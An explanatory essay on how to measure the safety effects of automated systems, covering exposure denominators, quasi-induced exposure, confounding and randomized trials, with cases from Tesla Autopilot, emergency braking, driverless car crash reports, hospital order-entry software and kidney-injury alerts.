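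Tesla replied that the firm had "dismissed" all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that the analysis covered only about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. It also said its own figures for late 2018, from about two billion miles, showed fewer accidents with Autopilot. Randy Whitfield, the firm's president, answered in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* that he had accounted for every car and published the data.

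Whitfield has the stronger argument. The 5,714 cars are a small part of the fleet, but they accounted for 65% of the miles that NHTSA counted before installation. Miles driven in later years can't correct a calculation made in 2017. Tesla is right that early versions of Autosteer may be a poor guide to later ones. Whitfield's firm drew no conclusion about whether Autopilot is safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Insurance Journal (2019) that NHTSA's figure was a "back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency.

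### Installed does not mean in use

Even with perfect mileage data, NHTSA's comparison would not have measured what Autosteer does when it is steering. According to a footnote in the agency's report, the rates cover all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. In May 2018 the agency told reporters that the comparison was "cursory" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had made the comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which could have been a reason to investigate further. A rough calculation may be good enough for that, but by then Tesla had been quoting it as a measure of benefit for more than a year.

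A reader could have doubted the 40% fall without seeing any data. Autosteer can't prevent a crash while it is off, unless it changes how people drive the rest of the time. Tesla's manual told owners to use it only on highways and limited-access roads. If owners used it for every highway mile, and a fifth of airbag crashes happened on highways, Autosteer could cut the total by at most 20%, even if it prevented every highway crash. A 40% fall would require drivers to use Autosteer on the miles that produced at least 40% of the crashes, and a larger share if it failed to prevent some of them.

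Counting only the miles driven with a system on isn't always better than counting all miles driven by cars that have it, because drivers choose when to use the system and tend to choose easy roads. A regulator deciding whether to allow a feature needs to know how it affects all crashes in the cars that have it, including those of owners who misuse it or never use it. An engineer who wants to know how well the feature steers needs the miles driven with it on, along with a record of the roads and the weather. The public has never had the number of miles driven with Tesla's Autosteer on, and Hackaday pointed out that Tesla didn't give it even to the regulator.

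### Estimating exposure from the cars that get hit

When mileage data isn't available, evaluators can sometimes estimate exposure from crash data. Suppose cars with automatic emergency braking make up 30% of the cars that get hit from behind. Which car gets hit depends mostly on the driver behind, so cars with the system probably do about 30% of the driving. If they make up only 18% of the cars that run into someone else, they hit others about half as often per mile as cars without it.

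*Quasi-induced exposure* estimates exposure from crashes the system should not affect, called control crashes. Kahane and Dang's study of antilock brakes used the same idea, as did a 2006 Swedish study of stability control, which *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) lists among its evaluations. The Swedish study estimated a 16.7% fall in injury crashes other than rear-end ones, plus or minus 9.3 percentage points.

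The method has one advantage over an odometer, which records how far a car went but not where, when or who was driving. A police report on a car that was hit usually gives the weather, the hour and the driver's age, so the number of cars hit on wet roads at night is a rough measure of how much cars were driven in those conditions.

This method's weakness is that it assumes the system has no effect on the control crashes. That is questionable for emergency braking, because Cicchino found that cars with it were hit from behind 20% more often. Checking the assumption requires the mileage data that the method was meant to avoid.

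### Emergency braking measured both ways

Nine carmakers supplied vehicle mileage through PARTS, a partnership in which they and NHTSA pool data. For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), each provided odometer readings for one small SUV and one pickup from model years 2018 to 2023. The readings covered 8.6 million vehicles and came from dealer visits or the vehicles' own data connections. Analysts matched them with police reports from 16 states.

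Many readings were missing here too, but the analysts estimated the missing miles instead of counting them as zero. If a vehicle had readings in March and the following September, they assumed steady driving in between to estimate its mileage at the end of the year. They tested this method by hiding known readings and estimating them. The typical error was generally under 500 miles, even when the readings were two years apart. Projecting forward from a vehicle's last reading was much less accurate and tended to overstate its mileage, so they projected no more than one year ahead.

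| | With emergency braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Miles (billions) | 66.8 | 23.7 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Got hit from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Hit the vehicle in front, per billion miles | 91 | 220 |
| Got hit from behind, per billion miles | 388 | 443 |
| Hit the vehicle in front, per 100 times hit from behind | 24 | 50 |

The vehicles with emergency braking ran into others 58% less often as measured by mileage and 53% less often as measured by quasi-induced exposure. Both figures are crude, because vehicles with the system are newer and differ in other ways. After PARTS adjusted for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, the reductions were 50% by mileage (interval 47% to 53%) and 48% by quasi-induced exposure (44% to 51%).

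The crude results differ because the equipped vehicles also got hit 12% less often per mile. Multiplying the two effects gives the mileage result:

$$(1 - 0.53) \times (1 - 0.12) \approx 1 - 0.58$$

After adjustment, control crashes fell by 6% (interval 1% to 10%). A second version of the model, which treated each vehicle separately, also gave a 6% fall but with a wider interval, from a 3% rise to a 14% fall. If the fall is real, quasi-induced exposure slightly understates the benefit of emergency braking, because the method assumes that braking has no effect on control crashes.

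The error would be worse in the other direction. Suppose emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car hits the one in front but makes the equipped car 20% more likely to be hit from behind, as Cicchino's figures imply. Quasi-induced exposure would then give a reduction of 58% instead of 50%, since 0.5 divided by 1.2 is about 0.42. The method would count the extra crashes as extra driving, so the new harm would make the system look more effective.

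In the PARTS data, vehicles without emergency braking got hit about twice as often as they hit others (443 versus 220 crashes per billion miles). If emergency braking prevents half of the crashes in which these vehicles hit others but adds 20% to those in which they get hit, the net reduction is only about 21 crashes per billion miles. If the crashes in which they get hit instead fall by 6%, the net reduction is about 137. An evaluator who used only quasi-induced exposure could not tell which had happened.

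The PARTS result is the better guide for recent SUVs and pickups, and it suggests that the trade-off Cicchino found has shrunk or disappeared. PARTS also cites a separate study that found a fall in such crashes among pickups. Newer systems may brake earlier and less abruptly, or the people who buy vehicles with emergency braking may be more careful. The odometer data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the driver's age or sex, the weather or the time of day.

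The crash rate in the mileage data was also well below the national rate, at 2.17 vehicles per million miles compared with 3.46. Overstated mileage could be part of the reason. An error of the same size in both groups would cancel out in the comparison, but newer vehicles report their mileage more completely, so the errors may differ.

### A wide interval for lane systems

PARTS ran the same comparison for systems that warn drivers and steer back when a vehicle drifts out of its lane, using crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. By mileage, these crashes were 13% less common with the system, with an interval from a 40% fall to a 25% rise. By quasi-induced exposure, they were 15% less common, with an interval from a 26% fall to a 3% fall. The quasi-induced exposure result alone would suggest that lane systems work, but the mileage result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect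 or some harm.

PARTS attributes the interval's width to the small number of crashes, especially the 773 among vehicles without the system. That can explain only part of the width, because chance variation in counts of 773 and 2,352 would by itself give an interval only about 14 points wide. The mileage model also allowed for more variation between groups of vehicles than chance would produce, and it compared vehicles of the same model year and state, where those without the system may have been scarce. The narrower interval may therefore reflect stronger modeling assumptions as much as better evidence.

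Drivers often switch lane systems off, and the systems can't work where they can't detect the lane markings. PARTS had data on which vehicles left the factory with a lane system, but not on whether it was on when they crashed. If drivers kept it on for half their miles, a 13% overall fall in these crashes would mean that it prevented about a quarter of them while on. A buyer who always leaves it on might therefore see a larger reduction than 13%.

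### Comparing crashes without any mileage

Most companies with driverless cars don't publish their mileage. Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore examines which kinds of crash the cars have, not how often they crash. Jang took the reports that companies must send NHTSA, used a language model to sort the written descriptions into standard crash types, and compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. In 576 of them, no one was in the car to take over.

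Jang found two differences regardless of which crashes he counted as serious enough to include. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between 19% and 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The language model identified the crash type correctly in only about 74% of the cases Jang could check. But it overcounted single-vehicle crashes, so correcting those mistakes would make that difference larger.

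He also applied quasi-induced exposure to rear-end crashes. For every 100 times driverless cars were hit from behind, they hit the vehicle in front about 12 times (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the figure is 100, since each of these crashes has one vehicle in each role. The insurance institute's mileage-based results for Waymo give a similar ratio. Waymo had 91% fewer crashes as the striking vehicle and 40% fewer as the struck vehicle, so the ratio is 0.09 divided by 0.60, or 15 per 100. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

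Jang checked whether this ratio could have another cause. If driverless cars brake abruptly, people will run into them more often, and the ratio will fall even if the cars are no better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. He found that the driverless car was standing still far more often than a human driver's car would be in several other types of crash, but not in rear-end crashes, so he saw no sign of this bias.

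Three features of the federal data can mislead anyone who uses them. The first is that a tow doesn't always mean a crash was serious. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. If damage explained the tows, the other vehicle would be towed more often, because the automated vehicle is usually the one that got hit. But companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

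Empty cars make driverless crashes look milder here, as they did in the insurance institute's study. Someone was hurt in 28% of the serious driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. The comparison with occupied cars is also imperfect, because trips with a paying passenger may use different streets from trips to collect one.

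The last problem is that companies fill in the form differently. Waymo writes "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise wrote that the driver was remote. An analyst who selects "None" to find driverless crashes gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

The mix of crash types can't give a crash rate, however clean the data are. If a fleet had twice as many crashes of every type, each type's share would stay the same. A type's share can even fall while its rate rises. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them involving no other vehicle, and a driverless fleet has 400 over the same distance, 40 of them involving no other vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes make up 10% of the fleet's total and 20% of the human drivers' total, but the fleet has twice as many of them. Jang acknowledges this limit. His results help show where a system's errors differ from people's,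 and they cover companies that keep their mileage private.

### Orders, alerts and patient-days

Hospitals have the opposite problem from the Autosteer case because they can count exposure in several ways, and the choice affects the error rate. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* reports the same 492 medication errors as 10 per 100 orders, 780 per 100 admissions, and 967 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day). The rate per order makes errors sound occasional, but the rate per patient-day means that patients averaged about one error a day.

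Software can change how many orders people write as well as how many errors they make, so the three rates may not rise and fall together. At the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, changing a dose meant entering a new order and canceling the old one separately. If a system turned every order into two and the Moroccan unit still made 492 errors, its rate would halve to 5 per 100 orders, though patients would be no safer. Errors per patient-day have a similar flaw if the system changes how long people stay. In many wards, most prescribing happens around admission, so shorter stays can raise the daily rate even if each patient suffers no more errors.

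Westbrook and colleagues avoided both problems by counting errors per admission. This is usually the safest choice because ordering software has little effect on how many people fall ill. Researchers still need to check that the patients are about as sick as before.

Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, used four units of measurement in an Iranian ward for newborns: the patient-day, the medication-day, the order and the single medication within an order. They counted a patient-day as wrong if it contained any error. This measure makes sense to a parent who wants to know whether the day went right, but it understates improvement when errors are common. Suppose a baby gets ten medications a day, each with an independent 30% chance of error. About 97% of days would contain an error. Halving the chance of error for each medication would reduce that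 only to about 80%.

A rate per alert is the easiest to compute, since the software logs every alert, but it is also the easiest to misread. Smart pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein and warn when the programmed dose looks wrong, are a typical case. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports 15,720 alerts in 264,470 infusions, with staff overriding about 74% of them. If the hospital removed 8,000 alerts that staff always override, the override rate would drop to about 46%, but the pumps would prevent exactly as many errors as before. The rate also leaves out dangerous infusions that triggered no alert. Removing the ignored alerts wouldn't affect a count of changed doses per 1,000 infusions, but finding the dangerous infusions that the pumps missed would still take a separate review of the charts.

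The difference between software being installed and being used also matters for alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which critical care generated about 100 alerts per patient a day, and other research in which staff ignored up to 96% of alerts. If both held in one unit, the software would run all day but influence only about four decisions per patient.

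Ordering systems can make counting easier. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes an automated method that searches the order database for orders that clinicians withdrew and then placed again, for instance for a different patient. The same database supplies the number of orders. Researchers used the method to show that wrong-patient errors were more common in intensive care for newborns than on general children's wards. It can find only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, and it can't be used for years when the hospital kept its orders on paper.

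### When the rate falls and the total rises

The net effect compares harm over the same amount of activity. Automation often changes the amount of activity too, by making a task cheaper or more pleasant, and then total harm can grow even though each task has become safer. If $b$ is the harm per task in the human baseline, $s$ the harm per task with the system, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ the number of tasks before and after, then

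$$\frac{\text{total harm after}}{\text{total harm before}} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} \times \frac{s}{b}$$

If harm per task halves and use triples, total harm rises by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). When the harm rate halves, use can double before total harm exceeds its original level. With a 25% cut in the rate, use can grow by only a third, and with a 90% cut it can grow to ten times its original level.

Gallbladder surgery became safer around 1990, but an increase in operations offset much of the gain. Surgeons had begun removing gallbladders through several small cuts instead of one large one, which let patients recover much faster. In Maryland, Steiner, Bass and Talamini found that deaths per operation fell by 33% between 1989 and 1992, from 0.84% to 0.56%. But the rate of operations rose by 28%, and the total number of deaths did not fall significantly. Together, these changes imply a drop in total deaths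 of about 14% (1.28 × 0.67 ≈ 0.86), which is small enough to be hidden by ordinary year-to-year variation. If operations had risen by more than half, total deaths would have increased even though each operation was safer.

Whether growth of this kind is bad depends on what people would otherwise have done. If the extra patients would have lived with painful attacks and perhaps needed a riskier emergency operation later, the additional surgery may have spared them harm that the count of operative deaths leaves out. If they had mild symptoms and would have been fine, every operative death among them is an added one. Similarly, a robotaxi trip should be compared with human driving if the passenger would have driven home drunk, but if the passenger would have taken the train, the robotaxi adds a car trip that should be compared with the train journey.

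An evaluator needs to separate tasks that replace human work from tasks that would not have happened at all. For the second kind, the human baseline is zero, so any harm is additional and only the benefit of the task can justify it. Separating the two is seldom easy, but an evaluator of robotaxis could start by asking passengers how they would otherwise have traveled. The distinction matters most where a system makes a task very cheap, as AI agents may do for much office work. Publishing total harm alongside the rate takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has calculated the rate already has the total.

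## Separating the system's effect from other differences

An evaluator who has counted crashes and miles correctly can still credit a system with a difference it didn't cause. Cars with a driver-assistance feature often have different owners, equipment and routes from cars without it. A hospital that installs new software usually changes several other things in the same week. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, or design the comparison so that those differences don't arise.

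### Freeway miles and Tesla's Autopilot

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the distance its cars travel between crashes. One figure was for driving with Autopilot on, and another was for manual driving with only safety features such as emergency braking active. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of this gap came from the roads where people used Autopilot.

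Goodall used researchers' recordings of 28 cars, mostly Teslas and mostly driven around Boston. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which he treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual miles. He took the crash risk on each type of road from a larger study of 3,500 people driving their own cars. Those drivers had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, which is 2.01 times the freeway rate.

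In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it. If $r$ is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, and its rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, then

$$0.93r + 0.07 \times 2.01r = 23.9, \quad\text{so}\quad r \approx 22.3$$

The rate on other roads is then about 44.9. Goodall combined the two rates using the mix of roads in the larger study, where 28% of miles were on freeways:

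$$0.28 \times 22.3 + 0.72 \times 44.9 \approx 38.6$$

The same steps change the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%. On these assumptions, Autopilot would have appeared to cut crashes by 37% even if it had no effect on safety, because people used it on safer roads.

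The remaining 10% is very uncertain. In two of the quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it. Tesla published no crash counts, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval. The result also depends heavily on how much safer freeways are, which varies with the kind of crash:

| Crashes used to compare the roads | Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Autopilot's crash rate after adjustment |
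|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes in the larger study | 0.9 times | 47% lower |
| Severe crashes in the same study | 1.8 times | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 times | 10% lower |
| All US crashes in 2021, interstates and other roads | 3.2 times | 24% higher |

The first row looks like the best match for Tesla's figures, which count crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, but it rests on only about nine crashes. The last row includes many crashes too minor for Tesla to count. So we can't tell from Tesla's quarterly figures whether Autopilot made driving safer or more dangerous. Separate crash rates for each type of road, which Tesla later gave European regulators for Full Self-Driving, avoid the problem of comparing different types of road. Other differences remain, because drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the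 freeway, which are both risky moments.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a 2018 survey, fewer than 1% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers that young crash nearly three times as often as those aged 40 to 54. Tesla owners were slightly more likely than other drivers to be 75 or older, another high-risk group, which offsets some of the advantage. He estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same mix of ages as the country's drivers. This adjustment matters when Tesla compares its cars with the national average, but it doesn't change the gap between Autopilot and manual driving unless owners' use of Autopilot varies with age.

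### What partial automation adds to emergency braking

Partial automation, another name for Level 2 systems, usually comes in a package with emergency braking. A car with the package may crash less often because of the braking alone. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the emergency features. She used police reports from 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings. For Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, the numbers of crashes in which the Rogue hit the vehicle in front were as follows, per 100 million miles:

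| Equipment | On freeways | On roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| Emergency braking | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Emergency braking and partial automation | 8.9 | 6.6 |

After Cicchino adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer of these crashes on freeways than Rogues with emergency braking alone (interval from 45% fewer to no change). Someone who looked only at freeways, where the system is meant to be used, could easily have concluded that it worked.

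But on the slower roads, the reduction was 43% (interval 20% to 59%). Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and below 37 mph Nissan's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. Similarly, crashes in which the car drifted out of its lane were 25% less common on freeways and 31% less common on slower roads than in Rogues that had only lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back. Something other than the automation must have caused most of the difference on slower roads, and it may have caused the difference on freeways too.

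Researchers call this check a *negative control*, a comparison in which the system should make little or no difference. Any difference that appears suggests confounding. The check works even when the confounding factor is unknown, which is useful because Cicchino could identify only part of it. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a better package, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have the better ones, according to IIHS (2024). On freeways in the dark, Rogues with partial automation drifted out of their lane 43% less often than those with lane departure prevention alone. But better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain the whole difference. People who pay extra for the system may also be more careful drivers.

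Drivers' limited use of these systems is another reason to doubt the 26% reduction. In a trial with Volvo drivers, a similar system was on for 8% to 20% of freeway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used theirs as little, even a perfect system could not have reduced crashes by 26%. General Motors owners who used that company's system at all had it on for about 40% of eligible freeway miles. At that level of use, Nissan's system would have had to prevent about 65% of the crashes that emergency braking alone would have missed while it was on.

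A smaller benefit is still possible. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on freeways. If Rogues with partial automation did 36% of their miles on freeways and the others did 30%, correcting for that would make both reductions in rear-end crashes about 38%. If the difference in freeway share were larger, the freeway reduction would be the bigger of the two, as one would expect if the system worked.

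Cars with an extra feature may also have a better version of the system being studied. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 mph. An earlier study of insurance claims had found 13% fewer property damage claims for BMWs with emergency braking, and 25% fewer for those that also had adaptive cruise control. The additional reduction may have come partly from the better braking rather than from cruise control. Cicchino therefore left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her study.

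In BMWs, partial automation was associated with 11% fewer lane departure crashes on freeways than lane departure prevention alone. The interval runs from a 32% fall to a 17% rise, partly because the cars with partial automation had only 72 such crashes. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with Mazdas. Property damage claims were 13% lower with the smallest package of features and 39% lower with the largest, but the largest package came on newer cars with improved emergency braking. A buyer can expect fewer claims with the largest package, but the comparison can't show how much each added feature contributes.

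Cicchino fairly concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The president of IIHS went further and compared it to power windows and heated seats, but the data don't establish that it has no effect on safety, and the cars in the study had early versions. Even a perfect version could reduce total crashes only modestly, though, because the kinds of crash it might prevent, on the interstates where people mainly use it, make up about 6% of police-recorded crashes. If drivers used it for half their miles there, it could prevent at most about 3% of all police-recorded crashes.

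### Order entry at three children's hospitals

Three American children's hospitals checked whether deaths changed after they installed computerized order entry. In Pittsburgh, Han and colleagues found that the death rate more than doubled. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no clear change in Seattle. At Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in Palo Alto, California, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found a 20% fall, described in a Stanford news article (Friedman, 2010).

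| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Palo Alto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 admissions to intensive care | About 97,500 discharges from the whole hospital |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Result after adjustment | Odds of death 3.28 times as high (interval 1.94 to 5.55) | Deaths fell from 98% to 77% of the number expected, a change small enough to be due to chance | Death rate down 20% (interval 0.8% to 40%) |

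Chance is a poor explanation for Pittsburgh's result. At the earlier death rate, about 15 of the 548 children who arrived after the hospital introduced the software would have died, but 36 did. It is harder to tell which change was responsible. The software was introduced everywhere in six days, and Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) point out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* that much else changed along with it. Staff could no longer order drugs for a child who was still on the way, a central pharmacy took over from a smaller one nearby, and doctors and nurses spent more time apart while doctors entered orders.

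Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, told Relias Media that an order for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, while a handwritten one took seconds. Nurses had prepared urgent drugs from a machine near the bed, but now had to wait for an electronic order. Delays like these could plausibly kill a very sick child. However, Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner (2006) note in *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* that Han and colleagues didn't measure the delays, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

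Seattle installed the same product after its leaders had met their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong. Staff had standard order sets that they could enter quickly, they could still get emergency drugs without the software, and managers urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited these preparations. Among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, the death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. If about half of these children came before the change, a rough confidence interval runs from a 70% fall to a 50% rise. This interval is too wide to show a benefit, but it rules out an increase as large as Pittsburgh's.

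The Palo Alto hospital spent 18 months preparing for the launch. Longhurst said in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that staff ran the software alongside paper beforehand, and kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months because they couldn't register those babies quickly enough. But the hospital had also introduced rapid response teams, which go to patients who suddenly get worse, changed its intensive care staffing, and started a training program for new nurses. Longhurst described the result as a correlation, and its confidence interval only just excludes no change.

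### Why before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the software

Since Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same product, the software alone can't explain why their results differed. The way each hospital introduced it is a plausible reason, but the patients also differed. The Seattle study covered only intensive care, while the transferred children in the Pittsburgh study went to whichever department they needed. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) concluded that the two studies were almost impossible to compare and so did not contradict each other.

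In Pittsburgh, the software, the new pharmacy arrangements and the staff's inexperience with them all began within a week. Nearly every child admitted after that week was exposed to all three, and no child admitted earlier was exposed to any. Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between the children, but no adjustment can separate the effects of changes that always occur together. If the hospital had moved the pharmacy three months before it installed the software, the deaths in those months would have given some indication of the move's effect.

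A hospital manager may not need to separate the software's effect completely from the effect of introducing it, because the hospital can't have one without the other. The manager would still want to know whether the danger passes as staff learn the system, and whether a slower introduction would avoid it. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that one organization whose mortality had risen found the causes and reversed the effect. If better preparation could prevent the deaths the software caused, the right response is to change the preparation rather than go back to paper.

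Pooling many before-and-after studies doesn't solve the problem. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis of studies from adult hospitals, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (interval for the reduction 29% to 69%). But 13 of the 16 studies compared the same places before and after the change. If hospitals tend to install software during wider safety campaigns, most of the studies will be wrong in the same direction. The interval reflects only chance variation, so it doesn't account for this shared error.

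### Control sites and longer records

Hospitals that don't change their software can serve as controls, like the paper wards in the Sydney prescribing study. The usual calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts their change from the change at the hospitals that did:

$$\text{Effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{new system}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no new system}}$$

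If the death rate rises from 4% to 5% at a hospital with new software and from 4% to 4.7% at similar hospitals without it, the software's estimated effect is an increase of 0.3 percentage points, not 1.

Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) used this method to study 17 US hospitals that switched to new electronic records, with 399 other hospitals in the same regions as controls. They compared older patients' outcomes in the 90 days before and after each switch. At the 17 hospitals, 30-day readmissions fell from 19.9% to 19.0% of patients, a statistically significant improvement, while deaths rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, which was nearly significant. Neither change was significant once the researchers accounted for the control hospitals.

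The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new software. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so. An average over 17 hospitals could also hide one where the switch went as badly as it did in Pittsburgh.

A longer record also helps, because it shows whether outcomes were already changing. Suppose a hospital has 11 deaths per 1,000 discharges for five years, then sets up rapid response teams, and the rate falls to 8 for the next two years. It then installs software that has no effect on deaths, and the rate stays at 8. The average for the seven years before the software is about 10.1, so comparing the averages before and after would show a 21% fall. A graph of the monthly rate would show that the drop came two years before the software.

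*CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that deaths at the Palo Alto hospital fell once after the rapid response teams started in 2005 and again after order entry started in 2007. The second decline is better evidence for the software than the overall average is. Longhurst's team also compared the hospital's deaths with the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals. These checks make it less likely that a general improvement in children's medicine explains the decline, but they can't rule out the hospital's own staffing changes.

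A study also needs a long record after the change. *Switch to electronic health records tied to fewer hospital deaths* (Dworetzky, 2018) describes a study of 3,249 US hospitals in which each electronic function already in place at the start was associated with 0.11 more deaths per 100 admissions. Over the following years, each of those functions was associated with a fall of 0.09 deaths per 100 admissions per year. At that pace, the disadvantage would disappear after about 15 months, so a study that ended after five months, like Pittsburgh's, could have reported a temporary harm as lasting. Hospitals that adopted electronic records early may also have had sicker patients, which would explain the higher starting death rate even if the software did no harm.

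### What randomization fixes

A randomized trial assigns the system by chance, so the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody measured. Any remaining differences are due to chance, and the confidence interval accounts for them.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a clinical decision support tool this way. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. Hospitals in the United States and Britain had already begun using alerts for it, reasonably assuming that noticing the condition would lead to better care.

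The trial covered 6,030 adults in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose blood tests indicated kidney injury, the hospital's software randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. For one group, an alert appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the chart. For the other, the software only recorded when an alert would have appeared.

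The alerts changed care a little. Within a day, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% of the others. Clinicians also recorded the diagnosis in 70% of cases, compared with 63%. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. This was a relative increase of 2%, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 13% rise. The interval excludes the 20% reduction that the researchers had considered large enough to justify interrupting clinicians.

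Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after decision support for kidney injury was introduced. They also cite a British trial, covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, in which alerts started at different times in random order. It found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths. The systems were not identical, so confounding may not be the only reason the results differ. But a review of 13 studies by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, also found no link between such alerts and lower mortality, though it found less worsening of the kidney injury. The trial by Wilson and colleagues is therefore good evidence against the alert it tested, but not against every alert for the condition.

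### When the effect differs between sites

Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died within 14 days whether or not their clinicians saw the alert. The hospitals did not all have the same result:

| Deaths within 14 days | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
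| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

The alert group had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals than it would have had at the control group's rate, and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. These differences almost exactly cancel, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have seen no effect on deaths.

The increase in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals was 82% (interval 22% to 172%). If the alert had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000. The control group's death rate was the same as those hospitals' rate two years earlier, so the difference was not due to an unusually low rate in the control group. For the teaching hospitals, the interval runs from a 26% fall to a 6% rise, so the apparent benefit there could easily be due to chance.

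There are also reasons to doubt that the alerts caused harm. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so choosing a pair afterwards gives up to 15 chances of finding a striking difference. A crude correction multiplies the probability of three in 1,000 by 15, which gives 4.5%. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduces the increase in deaths from 82% to 58%. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause, including extra fluids and overload from other alerts, and found none. It is hard to see how such small changes in care could have nearly doubled deaths.

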